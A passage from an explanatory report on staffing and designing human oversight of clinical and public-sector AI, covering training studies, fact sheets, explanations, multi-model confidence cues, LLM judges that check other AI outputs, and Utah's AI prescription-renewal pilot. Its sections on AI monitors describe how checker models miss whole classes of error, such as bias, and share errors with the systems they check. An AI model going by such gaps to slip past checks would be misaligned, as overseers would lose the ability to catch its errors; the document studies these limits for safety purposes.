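The main objection to dividing oversight is that each person can assume somebody else is dealing with the problem. *AI Governance in Health Information Practice* warns against spreading responsibility across departments without defining who is accountable. Gaube and colleagues documented an imaginary hiring system that scores applicants' recorded interviews. By writing down the roles and decision thresholds, they found that responsibility could become diffuse even between two formally designated overseers.

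The system in the example transcribes poor-quality audio less accurately, especially when English is not the applicant's first language, and this can lower the applicant's score. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician looks at group results, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair. The technician and the compliance officers can both stop the system, and everyone decides for themselves when to act. A technician who saw low scores for one group could therefore wait for the compliance officers to call them unfair, while the compliance officers assumed that the technician would already have stopped the system if the fault were serious.

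Adding a second overseer can make a team less likely to act. Suppose one person working alone would stop a faulty system 90% of the time. Two people who acted independently and just as reliably would stop it 99% of the time. But if each relied on the other and acted only 60% of the time, together they would stop it only 84% of the time. In this example, two overseers are worse than one if each acts less than about 68% of the time.

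The usual reply is that an organisation can write down who does what. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* advises settling before deployment who reviews performance, who responds to an alert, how staff document disagreements and how the hospital investigates harm. A stopping rule can also make the decision to suspend a tool partly automatic. Suppose a department scans 210 heads a week and its tool normally flags 17% of them, or about 36. The rule could require the safety officer to suspend the tool that day if the number flagged in a week fell below 20 or rose above 53. Chance alone would rarely take the count outside those limits.

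This rule would catch a broken connection to the scanner but not the missed chronic subdural bleeds, because they would change the number of flags by less than one a week. The department would need a second rule, such as one requiring an investigation after three similar misses. Written rules can cover only problems that someone has anticipated, so at least one person also needs authority to stop the tool for an unexpected reason. The department must also be able to work safely without the tool, or that person will hesitate to stop it.

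The hiring example partly supports this reply, because writing down the roles exposed the confusion. But the team existed only on paper, so the exercise does not show that real overseers would follow the document. A hospital could easily test whether its staff would do so by sending a fake error report through its own system and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can suspend the tool.

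A hospital could also make one senior person responsible for all of its clinical AI. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* proposes a chief health AI officer, who would vet new tools, monitor them and withdraw those that perform poorly. Everyone would then know whom to call, but the officer would need both clinical and technical knowledge, or advisers who supplied what was missing, so the hospital would still face much of the original hiring problem.

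### Checks between overseers

Johann Laux, who described the organisation that trained its overseer with two sheets of paper, proposes building distrust into the design of oversight. Overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, so other people should be able to check them. Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it is made from those who review or correct it afterwards, and suggests several safeguards, mainly for public bodies:

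- Organisations should justify their choice of overseers, ideally with evidence from tests that those people can do the job.
- Groups should make some decisions, so that one person's bias or self-interest matters less.
- Outside auditors should rotate, so that they depend less on repeat business from the company they audit.
- Oversight bodies should have limited powers and similar technical competence, so that each can challenge the others.
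- People affected by a decision should be able to appeal.

Some of these proposals are hard to carry out when qualified staff are scarce. Rotation, for example, would reassign an auditor who has just learned how a tool fails. Laux acknowledges this problem and suggests combining rotation with a minimum level of competence. A hospital with only one suitable analyst could instead have a different manager review the analyst's conclusions, although that manager might miss technical mistakes.

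Combining judgments doesn't help much with fewer than three people, because two who disagree have no majority. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. In practice, they may all have seen the same AI output first, and automation bias could lead them to the same mistake. Three reviewers per scan would also triple the staffing. The extra people are easier to justify for infrequent decisions with wide effects, such as whether to reinstate a tool after a serious fault.

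### What the team still has to know in common

Dividing the work reduces how much each person has to know, but specialists must still recognise when they need something a colleague knows. In the sepsis case, an engineer and a doctor would find the fault only if the engineer asked what a test order means, or the doctor asked which data the model uses.

A basic level of shared knowledge would probably include:

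- what the tool's output means and which patients it is intended for
- which errors matter most to patients
- what normal performance looks like at that site
- what information an error report must contain, and who receives it
- who can suspend the tool, and how staff work without it

An analyst has to know that chronic and acute bleeds look different, or the monthly figures will combine them, but does not need to be able to read a head CT. The radiologist can leave calculating confidence intervals to the analyst, who may never hear about a miss unless the radiologist knows that even a single one is useful evidence after the patient's report has been corrected.

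*Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education*, a study based on experts' views, similarly separates developers, who evaluate individual systems, from leaders, who need to understand regulation, infrastructure and accountability. One expert pointed out that when 30 clinical departments each say their tool matters, the hospital has to judge which algorithms are sound. To make that judgment, leaders need to know whether each tool suits its department's work, as well as its technical score.

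Some teams will still need someone to translate between the two groups. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example, system and safety engineers trace controllers' complaints to their causes and turn them into technical specifications for developers. Experienced controllers with technical training also test the AI and look for errors common to several sectors. The team needs some people with both kinds of knowledge, but far fewer than if every controller needed both.

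For hospitals, this could mean one such person for each site or group of sites instead of one on every shift. The US has too few certified clinical informaticians for even one per hospital, and many of these doctors already have other work. Most hospitals would have to share a specialist or teach existing staff enough to do the translating.

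## Training and software that help reviewers judge an AI system

A hospital without enough people who know both the field and the AI system can try to help the staff it has by training them, describing the system to them more clearly, choosing software that displays its reasons or warns of doubtful outputs, or having a second AI system check the first. Most of these aids help staff understand the system rather than the field. A radiologist can learn in an afternoon what a bleed detector tends to miss, but an analyst can't learn to read a head CT that quickly.

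### General courses on AI

The trial in Pakistan of doctors with 20 hours of AI training had no untrained group. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) had one, but its participants were French pupils aged 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, 76 pupils learned how language models work and fail, and practised checking a chatbot's answers. Two days later, they and 40 untrained pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. For three of the problems, the researchers suggested a prompt that left out information the chatbot needed.

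The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, while the untrained pupils accepted 66.7%. After accepting one, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for untrained pupils. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Trained pupils accepted good prompts nearly as often as untrained pupils (74.4% against 79.2%, a difference that could be due to chance), so the workshop hadn't simply made them suspicious of every prompt.

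The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Two days is also a short time. The study is fair evidence that a brief course can change how people use a chatbot within the same week, but weak evidence that a trained doctor will catch more errors the following year.

Reading about AI may help reviewers less than practising with it. In another experiment, students solved maths puzzles using recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Reading a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not significantly reduce how often they followed the wrong recommendations, but it led them to ignore more of the right ones. A course with that effect would raise f, the share of right outputs that reviewers spoil, without clearly raising h, the share of errors they correct.

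A hospital that evaluates its course with a questionnaire could easily miss this. In the French study, pupils' descriptions of their own skills did not reliably predict what they did. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports experiments in which people with higher AI literacy were more confident about their AI-assisted work but judged it less accurately. This correlation does not show that courses cause overconfidence.

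Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limits and then a case to diagnose, first alone and then with a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did, so they seem to have known that it had changed their minds, but not whether it had helped. The study had no comparison group without the lecture, so it can't show whether the lecture reduced the number of students whose accuracy fell.

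### Practice on the system itself

Practice on saved cases can show reviewers what a particular tool gets wrong at a particular hospital, which a general course cannot. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami et al., 2023) describes a randomised online experiment in which novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI prediction. With practice, the novices came to disagree with the AI in much the same pattern as experienced workers. They relied on the written accounts of each case, which the AI did not have.

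This is encouraging, but the experiment does not show that practice improved error detection. It measured resemblance to experienced workers, and nobody knows how often those workers are right. Even so, the starting point in real agencies is low. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that call screeners in Allegheny County had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool they used.

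For clinicians, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, in which clinicians assess the patient before they see the AI's answer. For a bleed detector, such practice could work like this:

1. An analyst collects 60 old scans with a settled diagnosis, including 20 on which the software missed a bleed.
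2. The radiologist reads each scan, records a diagnosis, looks at the software's result and decides whether to change anything.
3. The radiologist immediately sees the right answer and whether the software often makes that mistake.
4. The department measures h and f on a second set of scans that the radiologist has not seen.

The first set takes three hours at three minutes a scan. The practice is worth the time because it gives the radiologist feedback. In ordinary work, at the Danish hospital's miss rate, they would have to read about 2,100 scans to encounter 20 misses, and would never find out about the ones they overlooked.

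The main risk is that radiologists get used to seeing errors in a third of practice scans and then distrust the software in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. Telling them the real rate should help. The department could also plant an occasional error in daily work, as long as it reveals the error before the radiologist finishes the report. But the evidence for these methods is indirect. A convincing trial would randomly assign reviewers to practice on their own system or take a general course, then test both groups on new errors months later.

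Child protection agencies have a harder time giving screeners feedback because they rarely know the right decision. They could instead have screeners practise spotting planted technical faults, such as a score that the software calculated from an empty history when the family has a long one. That score is certainly wrong, even though nobody knows what will happen to the family.

### What a fact sheet has to contain

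Some of the information reviewers lack would fit on a page. For *Sibyl* (2021), researchers watched teams of child welfare screeners discuss cases with the help of a score from 1 to 20. The score was based on the likelihood that a child would be removed from home within two years. The screeners understood the consequences of their decisions well, but one said they did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

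A fact sheet for reviewers would have to turn the score into a frequency, such as how many of every 100 children with a score of 18 entered foster care within two years. It should also list the records the model uses, how old they can be, and what information the model does not use, such as the content of the call.

*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, expects oversight staff to recognise unreliable outputs. A manual that gives only the overall accuracy does not help a nurse do that. An entry for a sepsis warning might look like this, with invented figures:

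| The nurse's question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does an alert mean? | The software rates this patient's risk of sepsis as high. On this ward, 85 of every 100 alerts were false alarms. |
| What does it mean if there is no alert? | Very little. The software missed 40 of every 100 patients who developed sepsis. |
| When is the score least reliable? | After a doctor has ordered a blood culture, because the order itself can raise the score. Also when nobody has entered vital signs for four hours. |
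| What should I do? | Examine the patient. If you are worried, call the doctor, with or without an alert. |
| Where do I report a mistake? | To the clinical safety officer. Report missed cases too. |
| How current is this? | Version 5, installed on 3 March. Figures from March to June. |

The entry gives error rates instead of accuracy because that wording protected the students better in Vicente and Matute's experiment. Writing the line about blood cultures required knowledge of both medicine and the model, but a nurse needs much less to use it. The best argument for good documentation is that one scarce specialist can write down a weakness once, and staff on every shift can then look for it.

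The nurse still needs to be able to recognise a patient who is getting worse, and the hospital has to collect the local figures and revise the sheet after each update. There is little direct evidence on how much such sheets improve decisions, but they cost so little that a hospital hardly needs to wait for it before using them.

### Explanations of single outputs

Unlike a fact sheet, which describes a system in general, an explanation covers one output. It is meant to help a reviewer reject an answer when the reason for it is bad. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed case descriptions with help from a systematically biased model. The sepsis review appears to describe this study when it reports that the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy and that explanations did not fully prevent the drop.

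Some systems explain their reading of an image with a heatmap, which colours the regions that influenced the result. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that heatmaps tended to make users less sure of their diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy still fell by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. A heatmap can show that the software relied on the wrong part of an image, but only to a viewer who knows which part is relevant.

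Language models can give their reasons in sentences, which are easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
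|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

In each range in the last column, the lower figure is for wrong diagnoses with correct explanations, and the higher figure is for wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations.

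Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no reasoning. They probably did better than that group because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and because they were somewhat more willing to accept its right answers.

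The researchers tried to separate these effects. The reasoning group still did better after they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. But the advantage was no longer significant when they used only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The reasoning therefore seems to have lowered f more than it raised h. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists.

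The result for the list is more useful to anyone designing a screen. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possible diagnoses can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth, even though it seems cautious to offer alternatives in case the first answer is wrong.

Explanations seem to help least when reviewers know little about the field, because recognizing a misleading explanation takes much of the same knowledge as judging the case without one. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

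Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, had 28 doctors each diagnose five cases of rare blood disease. They gave one diagnosis alone, a second after seeing a model's ten suggestions, and a third after reading its reasoning. The less experienced doctors improved significantly, but the specialists did not. When the model's list did not include the right diagnosis, doctors often failed to improve or got worse, even though they could read its reasoning before their final answer.

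Doctors sometimes reach the same wrong answer as an AI system without being influenced by it, because both find the same cases hard. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 simulated consultations, some with an assistant that displayed possible diagnoses and brief reasons. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see the suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. Seeing the advice therefore accounted for at most about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and even that difference could be due to chance. No group saw the suggestions without the reasons, so the effect of the reasons is unknown.

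An explanation is probably most useful when it contains a fact that the reviewer can check against another source. If a score comes with the note "No earlier referrals", a screener who has the family's long record open would notice the mistake. A fluent paragraph about why a scan suggests cancer is harder to use, partly because, as Spitzer and colleagues note, a model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

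### Warning cues from other models

A warning cue leaves out the reasons and signals how much to trust an output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues tested one in 2026 with 72 doctors who had already trained in using language models. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. A randomly chosen group also saw a cue. Qazi and colleagues described its design when they registered the trial:

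1. The top of the panel displays ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
2. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
3. The researchers average the three ratings.
4. A light next to the recommendation turns red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

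Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If the three models give confidence ratings of 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75% and the light is red. If the third rating is 75% instead, the average is 87% and the light is orange, as it would be if all three ratings were 99%. The doctors also saw a number, which conveys more than the colour, but an average doesn't show that one model disagreed.

Doctors who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered doctors' scores by 14 points, so the cue might recover about half of that loss, although the two trials used different models and doctors. The confidence interval also includes very small benefits.

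According to Syfrah (2026), which republishes the trial's registration, a doctor could earn 18 points for the best diagnosis and fewer points for plausible alternatives, supporting and opposing findings, and next steps, so the score is not a count of errors caught. The trial also tested the accuracy reminder and the coloured light together, so it cannot show which one helped.

Planted errors may make the cue look better than it would in practice. GPT-5.1 wrote the recommendations and helped to rate them, but the researchers added the errors afterwards, so it was rating mistakes it had not made. In a hospital, it would be rating its own conclusions, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis could also lead it to rate that diagnosis highly.

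The other two models help only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less useful for catching each other's.

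*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent raters that would be equally informative:

equivalent independent raters = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of raters and r is the correlation between their errors. Three models with r = 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Three people with r = 0.2, a typical value for human forecasters, are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people. Errors in medical judgments may be less correlated than errors in forecasts, but a hospital should not assume that three models provide three independent opinions.

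The choice of models matters because some pairs make the same mistakes far more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models on hard science questions. Among the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs. A hospital could choose its raters by testing several candidate models on errors its own system has made and keeping those that gave the errors low ratings.

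If all three models share an error, the doctor sees a wrong diagnosis with a high rating beside it, which may be worse than no cue. When the light correctly turns red, it can direct the doctor's attention, but the doctor still has to work out the right diagnosis, and the cue supplies almost no medical knowledge to help.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

A more ambitious proposal is to have language models monitor medical AI continuously and send doctors only the doubtful outputs. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) tested a model that rated answers to patients' questions about surgery, and its classifications on that task were close to those of physicians. The paper proposes using such judges alongside physicians, since they can apply fixed criteria to many answers and pick out cases for people to review. It also warns that a judge may make the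 same errors as the AI system it checks and that people may trust the judge too much.

The appeal of using a model to rate AI answers is mainly financial. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), a clinician's rating of one answer cost $9.17, while the most expensive model's cost about 12 cents. Rating 3,000 answers would cost about $27,500 with clinicians and $350 with the model.

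A checker could also save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose the imaginary benefits agency, with 2,000 recommendations a day and 20 errors among them, buys a checker that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct recommendations. It would flag 16 errors and 99 correct recommendations a day. Reviewing those 115 would take two people instead of the 34 needed to review all 2,000, but no one would review the other four errors.

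An 80% catch rate is realistic for AI judges on at least one difficult task. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared AI judges with clinicians who rated how chatbots handled suicide risk. The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" in 106 ratings, and the AI judges reported in the paper caught between 82 and 90 of them. They missed the other 16 to 24, which are the kind of response a hospital would most want a person to see.

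Williams and colleagues show that an AI model used to check answers can miss an entire type of error. They compared how five models and six clinicians judged answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The best model matched the clinicians on four of 11 criteria, and the best combination of models on five. None of the models found demographic bias in about 3,000 answers, although local clinicians did. The models also agreed with one another more than with the clinicians, so an organisation that took their agreement as proof of accuracy would have concluded that there was no bias. The researchers used simple prompts, and better instructions that include local medical guidelines might narrow the gap.

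Using a second system to check the first also requires someone who understands the checker. Someone must decide how readily it should flag possible errors, learn which errors it misses, and test it again when its provider updates it. A third system added to check the second would need the same oversight.

A checker could still reduce the number of people who need this knowledge, because one checker might serve several tools. A hospital could then employ one specialist who knows the checker well instead of teaching every reviewer about every tool. The specialist would need clinicians to examine a random sample of the outputs the checker had passed, since the missing bias in Rwanda would never have appeared among the flagged answers. This could work in a large hospital, but a small clinic would be relying on two systems that nobody there understands.

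A checker can also make it harder for a doctor to overrule an AI tool. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that relying on doctors to catch AI errors shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. It describes an endocrinologist who judges a cyst on an ultrasound to be harmless, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. To override the tool, the doctor has to document and justify not doing a biopsy, and the patient could come to harm if the tool was right. If a checker prone to the same error confirmed the flag, the doctor would have to overrule two systems with no more evidence about the cyst.

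## What organisations do when they cannot staff the role

Training, fact sheets and checking software reduce how much each reviewer has to know, but an organisation still needs people who can test the system and recognise its errors. An organisation that cannot find such people can go without the system, delay or narrow its use, rely on the vendor, keep reviewers in name only, or stop having people check every case.

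### Going without the system

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, which estimates things such as a patient's risk of sepsis. The federal survey data that Chang and colleagues analysed differ widely by type of hospital:

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Users that test it for accuracy | Users that test it for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
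| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| Uses the leading brand of record software | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another brand | 50% | 52% | 45% |

The testing columns appear to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Multiplying the first two columns shows that about 65% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 15% of independent hospitals use predictive AI and test most of it for accuracy. The share that uses it without reporting such tests is almost the same in the two groups, at 21% and 22%. The big difference is that 63% of independent hospitals use no predictive AI.

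These correlations do not show that a lack of qualified staff keeps hospitals from adopting AI. A large hospital group that can afford data scientists can also afford record software with built-in predictive models. Among hospitals using AI, 90% of those with the leading brand of record software had models from their record software company, compared with 59% of those with other brands. Some hospitals may therefore use AI mainly because it came with software they had already bought. To isolate the effect of staffing, researchers would have to compare hospitals with the same software and similar budgets but different numbers of qualified people.

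If a hospital goes without an AI system because nobody can oversee it, how much patients lose depends on the system. A hospital that never installed the Epic sepsis model probably missed little, but judging by the MASAI trial, a breast screening service that sees 10,000 women a year might find about 14 fewer cancers at screening without AI.

### Delaying or narrowing its use

Organisations have little reason to announce that they postponed a system because they had nobody to oversee it. The federal survey also misses these cases, because it covers which kinds of model hospitals use, who developed them and who evaluates them, but not which ones hospitals postponed or rejected. A hospital that postponed a bleed detector because it had no safety officer would look the same in the figures as one that never considered buying it.

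None of the closest examples is a documented case of an organisation delaying an AI system because it lacked people to oversee it. Before introducing a tool, Stanford calculates how many more clinicians it would require, but its chief information officer did not name a tool that the hospital had held back as a result. Jefferson Health had too few people to follow up what its MRI search found, but Becker's Hospital Review does not report that it stopped the search. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis model because of false alarms, not because it lacked reviewers. EU legislators postponed the duty to find competent overseers, which gives deployers more time to recruit but does not delay the systems.

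Narrowing a system's use reduces how much its reviewers have to know. A hospital could switch on its bleed detector only when a radiologist trained on the tool is on duty, or use it only for the types of bleed it detects well. The first option would often leave the detector off at night and on weekends, when a tool that moves urgent scans up the queue would help most.

### Relying on the vendor

Most hospitals that use predictive AI buy at least some of it. In 2024, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI had models from the company that supplies their patient record software, 52% had models from another company and 50% had built some of their own. Among independent hospitals, 23% had built any, compared with 55% of those in hospital groups. A hospital that builds a model employs people who know what goes into it, at least for a while, whereas a buyer depends more on what the vendor chooses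 to explain.

*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that Paige Nong and colleagues analysed survey answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to have done both. Nong warns that hospitals with fewer resources often buy models designed for patients who may differ from their own. The hospitals that most need to test models locally are therefore the least able to do so.

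The federal figures for 2024 look much better, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, but most of the gap comes from how the two analyses count:

| Hospitals that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Nong's figures are close to the 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so Nong probably used that stricter measure. On that measure, testing increased by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias, but the share of hospitals that do any testing hardly changed.

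Even the stricter figures may overstate local testing. The survey asked about evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes if its parent group had tested the model on patients at a distant hospital. Another 15% of hospitals did not know whether their models had been tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether they had been tested for bias.

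Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, said near the end of his term that no US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to KFF Health News. His remark can be reconciled with the survey, because a hospital can truthfully report that it checked a model's accuracy once without being able to show that the model works in daily care. The same article describes a thorough comparison by Yale researchers that took several days on a supercomputer. They tested six systems that warn of a patient's sudden decline and found huge differences between them. A small hospital choosing among those six would have had little information except what the vendors told it.

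Vendors' figures can be badly wrong for a particular hospital. If a hospital like the Danish one trusted the figures in RAPID ICH's regulatory filing, it would expect about 53 false alarms per 1,000 scans and get about 240. Bias can also spread when customers don't test a product themselves. Conteh and colleagues cite a widely used healthcare algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. A customer that never tested it would have had no reason to suspect this.

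The US federal health IT regulator now requires disclosures about predictive models in certified record software. These give buyers some help, but somebody at the hospital still has to understand them and compare them with local results. Relying on the vendor is most defensible when many similar hospitals use the tool, the vendor shares those hospitals' error reports, and the hospital at least counts its own false alarms.

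### Keeping a reviewer in name only

Nominal review appeals to organisations because it lets them use the system and satisfy a rule on paper without hiring anyone. The Polish job centres and the Cigna denials are examples. Hospital executives have begun to acknowledge the problem. Penn Medicine's Sri Adusumalli told the Becker's conference that hospitals treat the human in the loop as a safeguard, and that relying on it is "not sustainable".

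The best-known criticism of oversight rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they defer to algorithms or override them in the wrong cases. He concluded that the policies therefore make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems, since agencies can answer the public's objections by promising a human check, without fixing the flaws. When harm follows, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker who approved the output.

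As a rough example, the imaginary benefits agency makes 2,000 recommendations a day, 20 of them wrong. Its managers believe that reviewers correct 60% of errors, so they expect 8 to remain. If the reviewers have 43 seconds per case and actually correct 5%, 19 remain. If the managers would tolerate 8 wrong decisions a day but not 19, false assurance has led them to approve a system that they would have rejected without the reviewers.

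Other evidence supports parts of Green's argument. The carers in England who viewed an AI-assisted assessment more favourably when it mentioned a human check could not know how thorough the check was. UK social workers are fully responsible for notes drafted by AI, which is close to the shift of blame that Green describes.

One reply to Green is that people sometimes do protect the public from a faulty system, as the Allegheny County screeners did when a technical fault produced wrong scores. Green could answer that those screeners had their own evidence and real discretion, and that an agency should have to show that its reviewers have both. The disagreement is then about how often reviewers work under those conditions, which no one has measured across agencies.

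Lawmakers can also deny organisations any legal advantage from nominal review. Under the UK regulator's approach, if a manager barely looks at an applicant's rejection before approving it, the decision still counts as solely automated. This works only if somebody checks how carefully managers review decisions, and an employer's records may not show how long a manager looked.

The worker does not always get the blame, since the Cigna patients sued the company. Removing the duty to review would not by itself make agencies accept responsibility. A claimant could then have no person to appeal to, and the agency could blame the software.

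Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This is stronger than a rule that only requires a reviewer, and it fits the evidence that workload and authority matter as much as knowledge. But it doesn't remove the staffing problem, because a council with nobody who can oversee a risk score probably has nobody who can test the oversight. It would need a shared service to do the testing, or would have to go without.

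### Removing case-by-case review in Utah

Utah is openly trying to do without a doctor's check on each prescription renewal. In January 2026, an AI service from Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there, under an agreement in which the state set aside some of its licensing rules for the pilot. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients pay $4 and choose from about 190 medicines.

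The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software looks for a more recent prescription in a national database. If the dose or schedule has changed, it passes the case to a doctor.
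3. The AI asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It then applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor.

It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one of Doctronic's doctors. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

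The doctors' checks shrink in three phases:

| Phase | Patients in the original agreement | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, but afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, only 10% of cases are checked in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them.

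The state later made the first phase longer. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now has to reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the office has to approve each move to phase two. The agreement lists at least nine classes of medicines, such as heart drugs and eye drops. If each counts as a group, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250. This is sensible, because 250 successful renewals of allergy tablets would reveal little about blood thinners. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

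### What the early results show

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When a doctor wanted more information instead, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two agreed with the AI 97% of the time. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

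The 97% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because second doctors reviewed only the cases where the first doctor disagreed with the AI, which could raise the rate but never lower it. Out of 1,000 recommended renewals, the first doctor would approve 910 and question 90, and the second would side with the AI on about 60 of those 90, bringing agreement to 97%. If second doctors had also read the 910 approved cases and questioned 9% of them, another 82 would have been disputed.

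All the reviewers worked with Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, the doctor might not have known to ask about it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but two doctors and an AI can agree on a renewal that later harms the patient. The state has started an independent evaluation.

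About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company has since said publicly that there were no adverse events. The numbers are too small to rule out rare harm. If nothing goes wrong in n cases, the highest rate of harm that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

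highest plausible rate of harm = 3 ÷ n

From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites from the radio station KUER. That is far below what a 72% approval rate would suggest. Many patients may have dropped out before the AI reached a decision, for instance at the identity check, or the two figures may count different things. Even if none of 600 renewals caused harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as one in 200, and that assumes patients and doctors would have reported any harm.

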